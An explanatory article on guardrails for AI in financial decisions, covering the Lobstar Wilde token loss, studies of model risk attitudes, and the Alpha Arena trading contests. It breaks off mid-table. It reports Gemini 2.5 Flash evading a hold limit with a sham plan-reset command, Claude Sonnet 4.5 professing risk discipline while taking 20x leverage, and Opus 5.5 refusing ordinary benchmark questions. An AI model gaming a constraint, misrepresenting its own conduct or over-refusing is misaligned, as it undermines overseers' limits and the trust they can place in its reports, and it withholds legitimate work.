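# Guardrails for AI in financial decision-making, beyond prompt engineering

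## What can go wrong when a language model decides about money

Banks, brokers and private investors use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help decide on loans, portfolios and trades. Some of these systems also place the order or send the payment. A guardrail is any control that limits what a model's output can cause. The most familiar way to steer a model is prompt engineering, which means changing the instructions and examples it reads, but nothing outside the model enforces them. Other guardrails work outside the model, in the software, procedures and people between its output and the money.

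### The Lobstar Wilde incident

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to turn the money into $1 million and "make no mistakes". According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers soon created a memecoin (a joke cryptocurrency with no business behind it) named after the bot and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet. The bot began sending small amounts of the coin to people who asked it for money on X. Two days after the launch, a user wrote that an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana network's currency) for treatment. The bot sent its entire holding of the memecoin, more than 50 million tokens.

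ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, valued the lost tokens at about $250,000, SolanaFloor at $441,000 and Pash at roughly $450,000. These are paper values, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by a market price at some moment. The recipient sold within about fifteen minutes and, by SolanaFloor's account, got only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers to absorb so large a sale at the quoted price. The transfer included none of Pash's original $50,000 except the $300 or so that the bot had just spent on more tokens. The publicity then drove up trading in the coin, which paid fees into the bot's wallet. Within days the wallet held over $300,000, but this was luck and not evidence that the bot had made a good decision.

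In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, attributes the mistake to lost memory. Another theory was a misplaced decimal point. OpenClaw, the software that ran the bot, stores long-term notes in files on disk, separately from the current conversation. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw prompts the model to save anything important to disk and then summarises the older messages. This time the session crashed first, because a tool call's name exceeded the 200-character limit and the model's provider rejected every request that contained it. Pash had to open a new session and told the bot to catch up by reading its old conversations. From those it recovered the habit of buying tokens and giving them to strangers, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million of them. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance after the purchase instead of before,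 treated the whole balance as the tokens it had just bought, and sent them all.

Finder, a personal-finance site, says instead that the bot misread a plain-language instruction. That fits badly with Pash's version, in which the bot understood the request but was wrong about its balance. Pash had access to the logs and gives by far the most detailed explanation, but is an interested party, and SolanaFloor reports that some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The dispute matters less for the choice of guardrail, because software that refused any transfer worth more than $1,000 would have blocked this one whether the cause was a decimal error, a lost memory or a misread request. Finder argues that the usual account protections would not have saved Lobstar Wilde, partly because the mistake happened before anyone could react. That is a good argument against relying on alerts and activity feeds,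 but it doesn't apply to a limit in the payment software, which blocks a transfer before the money moves and doesn't depend on anyone reacting.

### Models, agents and prompts

A language model writes text one piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, and a program picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the input for the next step. The same loan file can therefore get different decisions. If the model gives "approve" a probability of 60%, "decline" 30% and "refer" 10%, ten submissions of the file would produce about six approvals, three refusals and one referral to a human. Once "decline" has been picked, the most likely continuation is a list of reasons for declining, so a decision picked at random can read as if it were carefully considered.

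Operators can set the program to always pick the most probable next piece of text. This removes much of the variation in its answers, though a consistent answer can still be wrong. Some variation often remains because a server may group requests differently at different times, which changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. When two pieces are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked. Answers may also change because the provider has updated the model without changing its name.

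An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as write. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as an instruction to send a certain amount to a certain address, and ordinary software carries it out. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of an agent that helps a user bake a chocolate cake by working out the ingredients, finding sellers and having everything delivered with a printed recipe. The ability to act also makes an agent's errors more harmful. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that agents pursuing complex goals without human intervention could cause more serious accidents and make it harder to settle who is responsible for them.

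An instruction in a prompt is just more text in the model's input. It changes the probabilities of different outputs, often by a lot, but the forbidden output remains possible, and no separate component checks the output against the instruction. "Make no mistakes" is also weak because it doesn't specify anything to check. A more precise instruction, such as "never send more than $500", might have failed too. If Pash's account is right, the bot was treating the 52 million tokens as a $300 purchase, so the transfer would have appeared to comply. A few lines of code that multiplied the number of tokens by their market price would have produced a figure in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and blocked the transfer.

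### Bias, noise and oversized stakes

Bias is error that points the same way on average. A model that consistently underestimates losses on small-business loans is biased, even if it gives the same answer every time. In finance, the word often refers to unfair treatment of a group, and an error can be biased in both senses. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, by Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, reports on a workshop that European regulators and researchers held in 2024. It describes how biases in training data could lead lenders to deny loans to marginalised groups, which could happen if a model consistently overstates those applicants' risk. Such errors can also sustain themselves. The draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in June 2026 by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial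 authorities, notes that biased outcomes generate new data that then influences later decisions. For instance, an applicant whom a bank turns down never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid the loan.

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. For example, a model might approve a loan file six times and refuse the same file three times. A bank that runs each file once will not see this variation, because it has no second answer to compare with the first.

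For numerical estimates there is an exact relation between the two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average estimate minus the true value, and noise is the standard deviation of the estimates, the usual measure of how far they scatter around their own average. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. For example, a model might estimate the loss on a loan five times from the same file, and the true loss turns out to be 100.

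| Estimate | Error (estimate minus 100) | Squared error | Distance from the average estimate | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10 | 100 | −20 | 400 |
| 105 | 5 | 25 | −5 | 25 |
| 130 | 30 | 900 | 20 | 400 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 115 | 15 | 225 | 5 | 25 |
| **Average: 110** | **10** | **270** | **0** | **170** |

The bias is 10, so its square is 100. The variance is 170, so the noise, its square root, is about 13. The squared bias and the variance add up to the mean squared error, 270. This holds for any set of numbers because each error is the bias plus that run's distance from the average. Squaring that sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, and the cross terms cancel over all the runs because the distances from the average add up to zero.

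The formula shows how much each of two repairs would help. Subtracting 10 from every estimate would remove the bias and leave a mean squared error of 170. Averaging many independent runs would remove nearly all the noise and leave about 100, because an average of biased estimates is still biased. In this example the noise adds more to the mean squared error than the bias does, which nobody could have learned from a single run.

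The formula leaves out how much money depends on each judgement. An estimate of 130 when the correct figure is 100 hardly matters to a lender with a thousand such loans, but the same proportional error on one loan that ties up most of the lender's capital could close the business. Averages can easily hide such a costly error. An agent that makes 999 payments correctly and empties the account on the thousandth has a success rate of 99.9%. If each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal error, and the actions are independent, a test of five runs has about a 0.5% chance of catching it, while an agent that acts a thousand times has a 63% chance of making it at least once. Lobstar Wilde had sent small gifts without trouble before it sent the one that emptied its holding.

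A model can estimate the odds perfectly and still stake too much for the risk. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. The expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is $1.20 for every dollar staked. A risk-neutral investor, who chooses by expected value alone, would therefore stake everything and have a 40% chance of losing it all. The estimate has no bias or noise, so the mistake is entirely in the size of the bet, and repeating the bet makes ruin more likely.

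### Where models handle money

Much of the AI in finance is not a language model. The FSB's draft describes banks that approve or decline card and car-loan applications with older kinds of machine learning, which predict default from financial and behavioural data. Banks mostly use language models for the reading and writing around such decisions. One regional bank uses a model to extract figures from small businesses' documents and draft the credit proposal, which cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The extraction was over 80% accurate, which may be good enough for a draft that a credit officer will check but would be alarming in a system that paid out the loan by itself.

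Investment advice has moved in the same direction. In 2024, according to a workshop reported by Bagattini and colleagues, language models in automated advice services did little more than ask customers for information. By 2026 the FSB found several institutions using AI for customer profiling, investment planning and portfolio rebalancing, though it does not say how much of that work falls to language models. In payments, firms use AI to check customers' identities and look for suspicious transactions. One large international bank uses an agent to find new patterns of fraud and propose rules to catch them. Human analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, though the draft does not show how much of that fall was due to the agent.

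The FSB's draft found little evidence that institutions let generative AI trade with full autonomy, though they were exploring agents that scan news, generate signals and prepare orders. Retail investors may have started doing so sooner. Finder reported in August 2026 that Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull had all introduced AI trading agents for retail customers that year, and that all five leave the risk of a bad decision with the customer. The built-in protections differ considerably. Coinbase confines the agent to a separate sub-account, where the customer can cap the capital and the size of each trade, and Robinhood requires a separately funded account. Webull's disclosures describe no separate account, and the agent connects directly to the customer's main one. The US scheme that protects brokerage customers replaces assets that go missing when a broker fails, but it does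 not cover losses from an agent's bad trades.

Advising and executing therefore differ mostly in what happens after an error. Bad advice still has to pass a person, who may notice that the figure is absurd. An agent with permission to trade or pay removes that check, and on a blockchain the sender usually cannot reverse the payment. If the person approves every suggestion without reading it, however, the adviser is in effect executing. The FSB's final guidance, published in October 2026, took a stricter view of agents than the draft had. As CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports, the FSB dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", warned that agents "do not reason like humans", and asked firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI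 Regulation* (2026), the final text also notes that an agent's actions can change when it receives new tools or prompts, so a firm cannot assume that an agent will keep behaving as it did when the firm approved it.

Limits on stakes cap the loss from any one decision, even when the model is wrong about everything else. Coded rules check an output against the law, the contract or the state of the account before it takes effect, and block or correct it if it fails. Calculation tools do the arithmetic in place of the model, and fixed procedures set the order of the steps, so that an agent reads its balance before a purchase as well as after. Repeated runs show how much the model's answers vary, and allow a system to abstain when the answers disagree or confidence is low. Human review lets a person stop a mistaken payment, but it helps only to the extent that the person really checks. Testing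 with simulated money looks for all these errors before deployment.

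## How current models choose under risk

A model that recommends a portfolio has to trade expected return against risk. If it isn't told how much risk the client can bear, its default attitude to risk becomes part of the advice. Economists have long measured this attitude in people by offering them a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, and researchers now give language models the same choices.

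### Measuring a model's attitude to risk

A gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of 10 tokens. The experimenter offers various sure amounts in place of the gamble to find the chooser's certainty equivalent, the amount at which the chooser is indifferent between the two. A chooser with a certainty equivalent of 8 tokens is risk-averse, giving up 2 tokens of expected value, a risk premium of 20%, to avoid the uncertainty. A chooser with a certainty equivalent of 10 is risk-neutral, and one with a higher certainty equivalent is risk-seeking.

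In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2026) gave models from several developers a choice between this gamble and a sure amount. They tested eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15 tokens, 50 times each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of runs in which the model took the sure amount, and used the point where the curve crosses 50% as the model's certainty equivalent. A certainty equivalent of 9.5 counts as risk-neutral because the offers rise in whole tokens, so a model that rejects a sure 9 but accepts a sure 10, the gamble's expected value, scores about 9.5.

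A certainty equivalent can predict later choices only if it stays the same when nothing important has changed. The researchers tested this by repeating and rewording the question. In 37 structural versions, they kept the information and changed the form, for instance by writing "5 in 10 times" for "50%", putting the options in a table, or phrasing the task like a legal contract. The 31 semantic versions mostly added a sentence that should not affect a settled preference, such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer". At least one addition was relevant, though, because it told the model that its tokens would add up across rounds, which is a fair reason to gamble more. The researchers also varied the order of the options, the format of the answer, and whether the model saw all eleven offers together or one at a time.

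### The move towards expected value

OpenAI's full-size models have moved from caution to risk neutrality. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models moved less consistently, and the smallest GPT-5.4 model was still at 7.06, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of neutrality. Answers also became steadier over these generations, though not with each one.

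Mikaelson and colleagues measured how far the certainty equivalent moved, in tokens, for four recent models from different developers. The repetition row gives a standard deviation. The other rows give the largest gap between versions of the question, and the two rewording rows cover only the most stable 80% of versions.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
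|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repetition) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Structural rewording | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Semantic rewording | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Option order | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers together or separate | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

Lower values mean steadier answers, so Opus 5 varied far more than the other three. One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but this must be a slip, because the next sentences describe the same high numbers as instability. Just showing Opus 5 the offers together instead of separately produced the largest gap, 1.46 tokens, which is about 15% of the gamble's expected value.

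Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steadier because they calculate the expected value and act on it. A calculation gives the same result however someone words the question. In support of this, the older OpenAI models came closer to neutrality when they saw all the offers together or wrote out their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier. But most older models could already do the arithmetic. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and had two other models classify the explanations for more than 13,000 choices that went against expected value. Eleven of the fourteen models had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these explanations, and the figure was rarely wrong. (GPT-4o, at 52%, was an exception.)

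The larger change was that, among answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A model's written explanation may not show how it made its choice, but the choices changed in the same direction. In four of the seven families, the newer model treated almost every realistic scenario like a bare gamble with the same numbers.

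Some tests find risk aversion rather than neutrality. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models menus of investments described by expected return and standard deviation, such as 5% with a standard deviation of 10% against 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. All twelve were risk-averse, to degrees that differed between developers. The models had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for working, but this can't fully explain their risk aversion, because the menu stated the expected returns and a risk-neutral model only had to pick the larger one. The language of investing may itself encourage caution. Buchanan and Foster also found that moving an option within the menu, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. This rarely reversed the choice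 unless the two were already close.

### Reasoning models and odds taken from a history

How a model chooses under risk depends on its kind as well as its age. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and with an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. Leading reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, made choices that correlated with the imaginary chooser's at between 0.86 and 1. These models included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5.

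In one of the gambles, the chooser can take an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The gamble has the higher expected value, 4,000. If both amounts are losses, the gamble loses 4,000 on average and the certain loss of 3,500 is better, so a consistent risk-neutral chooser gambles for gains but takes the certain loss. Reasoning models were mostly consistent in this way, and the order of the options hardly affected them. Conversational models were less consistent between gains and losses, and the order affected them more. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical one often undid part of the improvement.

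Comparisons between versions of the same model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for the difference between conversational and reasoning models. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. A firm that replaces a reasoning model with a cheaper conversational one may therefore reintroduce errors that the newest models mostly avoid.

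Lenders and investors seldom know the exact odds, however, and have to work from records of past outcomes. In a second condition, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from the same gambles. The choices of all the leading models moved away from expected value. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, but the conversational models and most of the open reasoning models changed a great deal. Many models did better with the longer list, so the lists were not too long for them to read. Some of the gap may come from the lists themselves, because a short history can misrepresent the odds. An outcome with a 10% probability fails to appear in 20 draws about 12% of the time, and a model cannot then recover it from the list.

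### What the calculation leaves out

Expected value doesn't measure how a loss would affect the person who bears it, and a risk-neutral investor who stakes everything on a favourable bet can be ruined. A model can follow expected value and still look cautious in a familiar test, the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value (a half chance of $2, a quarter chance of $4), so the total is infinite, yet people usually offer only a small sum to play.

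In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models, mostly with extended reasoning switched off, on the St. Petersburg game, a coin-flip bet with infinite expected value. Depending on the randomness setting, 25 or 26 models bid a finite amount, with a median of $10 or $20, much as a careful person might. The researchers then capped the game at 20 flips, which makes its expected value $21 ($1 for each flip and $1 for the tiny chance of no heads), and 25 or 26 models bid exactly that amount.

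When the prompt set the player's wealth at $100 or $10,000, Huang and colleagues classed 13 of the 28 models as bidding the full amount or an infinite sum. A player who pays $100 for one game gets it back only if the first six flips are all tails, a one in 64 chance. A player who pays $10,000 needs the first 13 flips to be tails, a one in 8,192 chance. The low bids in the original game were therefore poor evidence that these models would protect a player's savings.

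Some models become more cautious as the sums grow. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, stating it in the prompt each time. GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk neutrality to a risk premium of about 8%. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5% to 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. At the top of the scale, a 15% premium means accepting a sure $8.5 million in place of a gamble worth $10 million on average. That much caution could be sensible for a family with one chance but wasteful for a fund that makes hundreds of such choices. A trial with a small account would understate how cautious these models would be with a large one.

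Models also differ in whether they are more cautious with other people's money. Opus 5's certainty equivalent fell from 9.10 when it chose for itself to 7.98 when it chose for a person, and Kimi K3's fell from 9.60 to 7.76. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 stayed at about 9.5 in both cases. Two advisers built on different models could therefore give the same client different advice even if both did the arithmetic correctly.

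Models departed from risk neutrality most often in a financial scenario, where the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a steady annual return, such as 5.5%, and an even chance of 12% or 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse here, though they were close to neutral in nearly every other scenario. In one answer, Opus 5 calculated that the gamble would multiply the fund by 2.16 on average over ten years, against 1.79 for a sure 6%. It still chose the 6% because pensions are fixed promises and retired teachers would have little chance to recover from a shortfall. Both are good reasons that an expected-value calculation leaves out. Rewording also did very little to change the models' caution in scenarios that spelled out a drastic consequence of a low result, such as the seizure of a bank. It changed their choices much more when the consequences were vague.

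A model can also be too cautious. Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, refused to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI system should have, it refused 89% of requests when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. It also refused up to a third of requests in some versions of the bare numerical gamble. A refusal loses no money directly, but a firm can't judge the risk from a refusal that depends on the order of the two options.

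### Advice that rests on a few client traits

An investment adviser has to decide which facts about a client matter and how much, whereas a lottery question supplies all the relevant numbers. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) generated 1,000 fictional clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance, investment timeline and other traits. GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 then built a portfolio for each client from a list of 20 products. No single portfolio is correct for a given client, so Ross and Lo looked at which traits the recommendations depended on. They fitted a simple statistical model that predicts each asset class's share of the portfolio from the client's traits, and measured how much each trait contributed to the prediction.

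The client's stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight in predicting the share of equities for GPT-4o, 55% for the full-size GPT-5.4 and 69% for its smallest version. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse: a decision that should draw on many factors comes to depend on one or two. They measure it by squaring each trait's share of the weight and summing the squares, which gives 1 if one trait has all the weight and a value near 0 if many traits count equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for equities, and risk tolerance alone accounts for nearly all of that, since 0.88 squared is about 0.77.

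US rules on suitable advice cover a client's capacity to bear losses as well as the willingness to risk them. A 70-year-old who needs the money in three years and ticks "aggressive" on a form has the willingness but not the capacity. A model that mainly follows the form could recommend putting far too much in shares, and nobody would notice from that one portfolio because it would match the client's stated wishes.

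A model can reasonably rely on one trait for some choices. GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts, for example, depended mostly on whether the client had an education goal, and one of the products was a college savings plan. The result for equities is more worrying because age, income and time horizon should all affect that choice. Ross and Lo tested only one developer's models. They also varied the traits independently, which produced some unlikely clients but was necessary to separate the effects. Age and savings tend to rise together among real clients, so it would be hard to tell which one a model was using.

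Requiring the models to look up current interest rates and market conditions on the web helped unevenly. In GPT-4o, the weight of risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42% for allocations to cash and savings, but only from 88% to 81% for equities. In GPT-5.4 Mini, its weight for equities rose by nine percentage points. All four models spread the money more widely when they searched, but the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios.

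### From lotteries to real decisions

The Rethink Priorities benchmark uses even odds throughout, but many of the worst financial losses are rare. Suppose a trade earns $10 with a probability of 99.9% and loses $5,000 otherwise. Its expected value is $9.99 minus $5, or $4.99. A model that overlooked the loss would value the trade at about $10, and one that put the probability of loss at 1% would value it at minus $40.10. That second error is less than one percentage point, but it makes a profitable trade look like a losing one. In the even-odds gamble for 20 tokens, the same error would change the expected value by less than 0.2 tokens.

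Ge and colleagues varied the odds, but their lowest probability was 10%. Research on people gives a reason to test lower ones. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) recount in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* that people who learn the odds from experience tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are. A model that works from past records could make a similar error without any psychological bias, since a loss with a 1% probability has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 independent records.

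Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict what a model does as an agent. The Lobstar Wilde bot was wrong about its own balance, according to its owner, and a lottery question that states every amount can't reveal such an error. Experiments with simulated slot machines are closer to trading because the model places repeated bets from one balance.

There is some evidence that a model's attitude to risk carries over between tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models fly a simulated drone through hidden wind, triage patients, and divide a portfolio among assets of low, medium and high volatility. Each model also rated the danger, so the researchers could tell whether it had misjudged a risk or accepted it. Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most to least cautious,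 in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

This agreement is encouraging, but it is perfect only when the exception is excluded, and a ranking does not show how much any model would stake. The models also differed in consistency. In the portfolio task, at similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always made the same choice, while Gemini 3 Pro made its most common choice only 70% of the time. Questionnaires are probably a worse guide than simulations. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) found that six small open models all scored "average" on a standard risk-tolerance questionnaire, yet no single formula for valuing money best described all their lottery choices, and for some models no formula fitted well.

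Models have improved most on simple choices with stated odds. Most leading 2026 models now give nearly the same answer regardless of the order or wording of the options, with Opus 5 as the main exception. The remaining problems are harder to see because the arithmetic can be right. A model's default level of caution may not suit the client or the size of the account, its advice may ignore most of what the client has disclosed, and its handling of rare, very large losses is mostly untested. An expected-value calculation does not account for how much a client can afford to lose, so that limit has to be set separately.

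## What prompts can and cannot fix

The easiest way to tell a model how much a client can afford to lose is to write it in the prompt. A prompt takes minutes to change and can cover things that are hard to code, such as what an adviser should ask a client who has just lost a job. Experiments and trading contests show that prompts change financial decisions, sometimes greatly, but the size and even the direction of the change can be hard to predict.

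### Asking for rational decisions

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models 16 questions from the psychology of human bias, repeating each question 100 times per model. Six questions tested preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten tested beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. The models dated from 2022 to 2024 and included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

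One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, it receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both parts are the same choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. But most people take the sure amount in the first part and gamble in the second, and GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs.

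The researchers then added one sentence to the start of the prompt, asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. This standard economic theory of choice under risk weights how much the chooser values each outcome by its probability. Averaged over the 12 models, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on the preference questions and 3.3 points on the belief questions, though the statistical evidence for the second figure is weak. A sentence asking the model to think like a real-world retail investor lowered the share on the preference questions by 3.9 points. These effects were small, and most of the errors remained.

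Longer instructions did no better, and one did much worse. For three of the questions about risk, the researchers followed the rational-investor sentence with a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility. The share of rational answers was about ten points lower than with the sentence alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The procedure called for a utility function in which each extra dollar is worth less than the last, but it gave no formula, so the model had to invent one and do the calculations itself.

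In another version, the researchers summarised the human biases that these questions test for and told the model to avoid them. Rational answers fell by 29 points. Bini and colleagues blame information overload. Describing the mistakes may also have made them more likely, since everything in a prompt affects the probabilities of the answer. Newer models calculate expected value much more readily, so these percentages probably don't apply to them. The result is still a good reason to test any instruction before relying on it, because this one looked sensible.

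### Advice for households

Detailed prompts did help newer models advise households. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a study in which Taha Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 people to write prompts about their situation, how much to save and how to invest. The researchers sent these prompts to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on behalf of simulated people in similar situations, and followed the advice from age 22 to 90 through random events such as job losses. Even with ordinary prompts, the advice was closer to the recommendations of standard economic models than people's actual behaviour is. The advice was to save during working life, hold diversified stock funds and reduce those holdings after age 45.

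The advice was weaker when people's circumstances changed. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that the models told people who had lost a job to cut their spending too sharply, even if they had savings to live on. The researchers therefore wrote prompts of their own, which set out the person's finances in full and stated assumptions about things such as life expectancy, retirement age and tax law. These prompts improved the advice on saving and spending and made the models rely less on rules of thumb.

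Prompts did not fix rebalancing, which means selling what has grown and buying what has shrunk to restore the intended mix. If shares double in value while bonds stay the same, a portfolio that began with 60% in shares ends up with 75%. The models tended to let this kind of drift continue. Ordinary software can calculate the necessary trades from a target mix, so this task hardly needs a language model.

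The results of ordinary prompts also depended on who wrote them. Prompts from people with low financial literacy led to 4.1% less simulated wealth at age 60 than prompts from people with high literacy. The gap was 5.7% between people who had never asked AI for financial advice and those who had, and 4.1% between women and men.

About two thirds of the gender gap came from differences in how men and women wrote their prompts. The rest arose because the models recommended fewer shares when an otherwise identical prompt contained "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man". A portfolio with more shares also carries more risk, so greater wealth does not prove that the advice was better. But a client's investments shouldn't depend on a choice of words. A firm could probably remove much of this variation by collecting the facts on a form and writing the prompt itself.

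### Six traders with the same prompt

Trading is a harder test because the decisions come every few minutes and each one can cost money. In October 2025, six models began trading cryptocurrency with $10,000 each in Alpha Arena, a public contest run by the start-up Nof1. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that every two or three minutes, each model received the same instructions, the latest market data and the state of its account, but no news. It could buy, bet on a fall, hold or close a position. It also chose its leverage, which is how much it enlarged a position with borrowed money. At 20 times leverage, a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes out the trader's own money in the position.

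Rewriting the prompt solved several problems during development. Models misread prices listed from newest to oldest, even with a note explaining the order, so Nof1 reversed the list. They also behaved inconsistently when the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, until the company clarified the terms.

Other instructions had more doubtful effects. In early runs, the models traded so often that fees dominated their results. Nof1 then asked for an exit plan for every trade, encouraged fewer but larger positions, and tied position size to the model's stated confidence. This put more money on each decision, but stated confidence appeared to have little to do with performance. In another version, the company allowed only three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided the limit by issuing a command to set a new trading plan, with a bland explanation, and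 then went back to holding.

One published trade shows how much risk a model can take while writing about caution. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth about $10,260. It wrote that "strict adherence to predefined risk thresholds" was paramount, then bought about $67,000 of bitcoin at 20 times leverage. If bitcoin had fallen by about 4%, the exchange would have forcibly closed the position. Bitcoin rose instead, and the trade made roughly $1,800 before fees.

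By the end of the season in early November, four of the six models had lost money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports losses of $6,267 for GPT-5, $5,671 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $4,531 for Grok 4 and $3,081 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek v3.1 gained $489 and Qwen3-Max gained $2,232, though a week earlier both had doubled their money. Together the six lost 28% of their capital.

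A ranking based on one run is very weak evidence of skill. In *Zero alpha*, magnusross (2025) simulated random trades in the same coins with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the simulations did as well as the leading model did at that high point. If six random traders each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, at least one would succeed about 47% of the time, so the contest could easily have produced a standout result without any skill.

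But one run is enough to refute a claim of safety. GPT-5 lost 63% despite the exit plans in its prompt, though one run can't establish how often a loss that large would happen. Patterns across many decisions are also more informative than a final balance. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38 under the same instructions, and Nof1 had also seen large differences in trading frequency in its trial runs.

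### A mode for preserving capital

In the next contest, season 1.5, the organisers varied the instructions. From 20 November to early December 2025, eight models traded contracts linked to US technology shares. Each model had four accounts of $10,000, one for each mode. New Baseline was the standard mode. Monk put preserving capital first and encouraged the models to trade less. Of the other two modes, one showed the models how their rivals were doing and the other made them use high leverage.

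According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), which republished a Bloomberg report, the 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, and only six made a profit. In the mode that showed rivals' results, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. A firm that has tested a prompt on one model therefore can't assume it will have the same effect on another.

*Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* (Lu and Wang) uses public trading records to compare seven of the models in the Baseline and Monk modes.

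| Model | Profit or loss, Baseline | Profit or loss, Monk | Average leverage, Baseline | Average leverage, Monk | Fees, Baseline | Fees, Monk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | +$366 | 9.1 | 5.7 | $966 | $298 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | −$1,252 | 8.1 | 8.6 | $907 | $529 |
| Qwen3-Max | −$4,137 | −$679 | 8.6 | 7.1 | $1,299 | $582 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | −$5,053 | +$730 | 9.4 | 9.4 | $1,305 | $1,923 |
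| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | −$1,915 | 8.9 | 8.8 | $2,086 | $364 |
| Kimi K2 | −$5,765 | −$1,045 | 9.2 | 8.5 | $2,114 | $1,830 |
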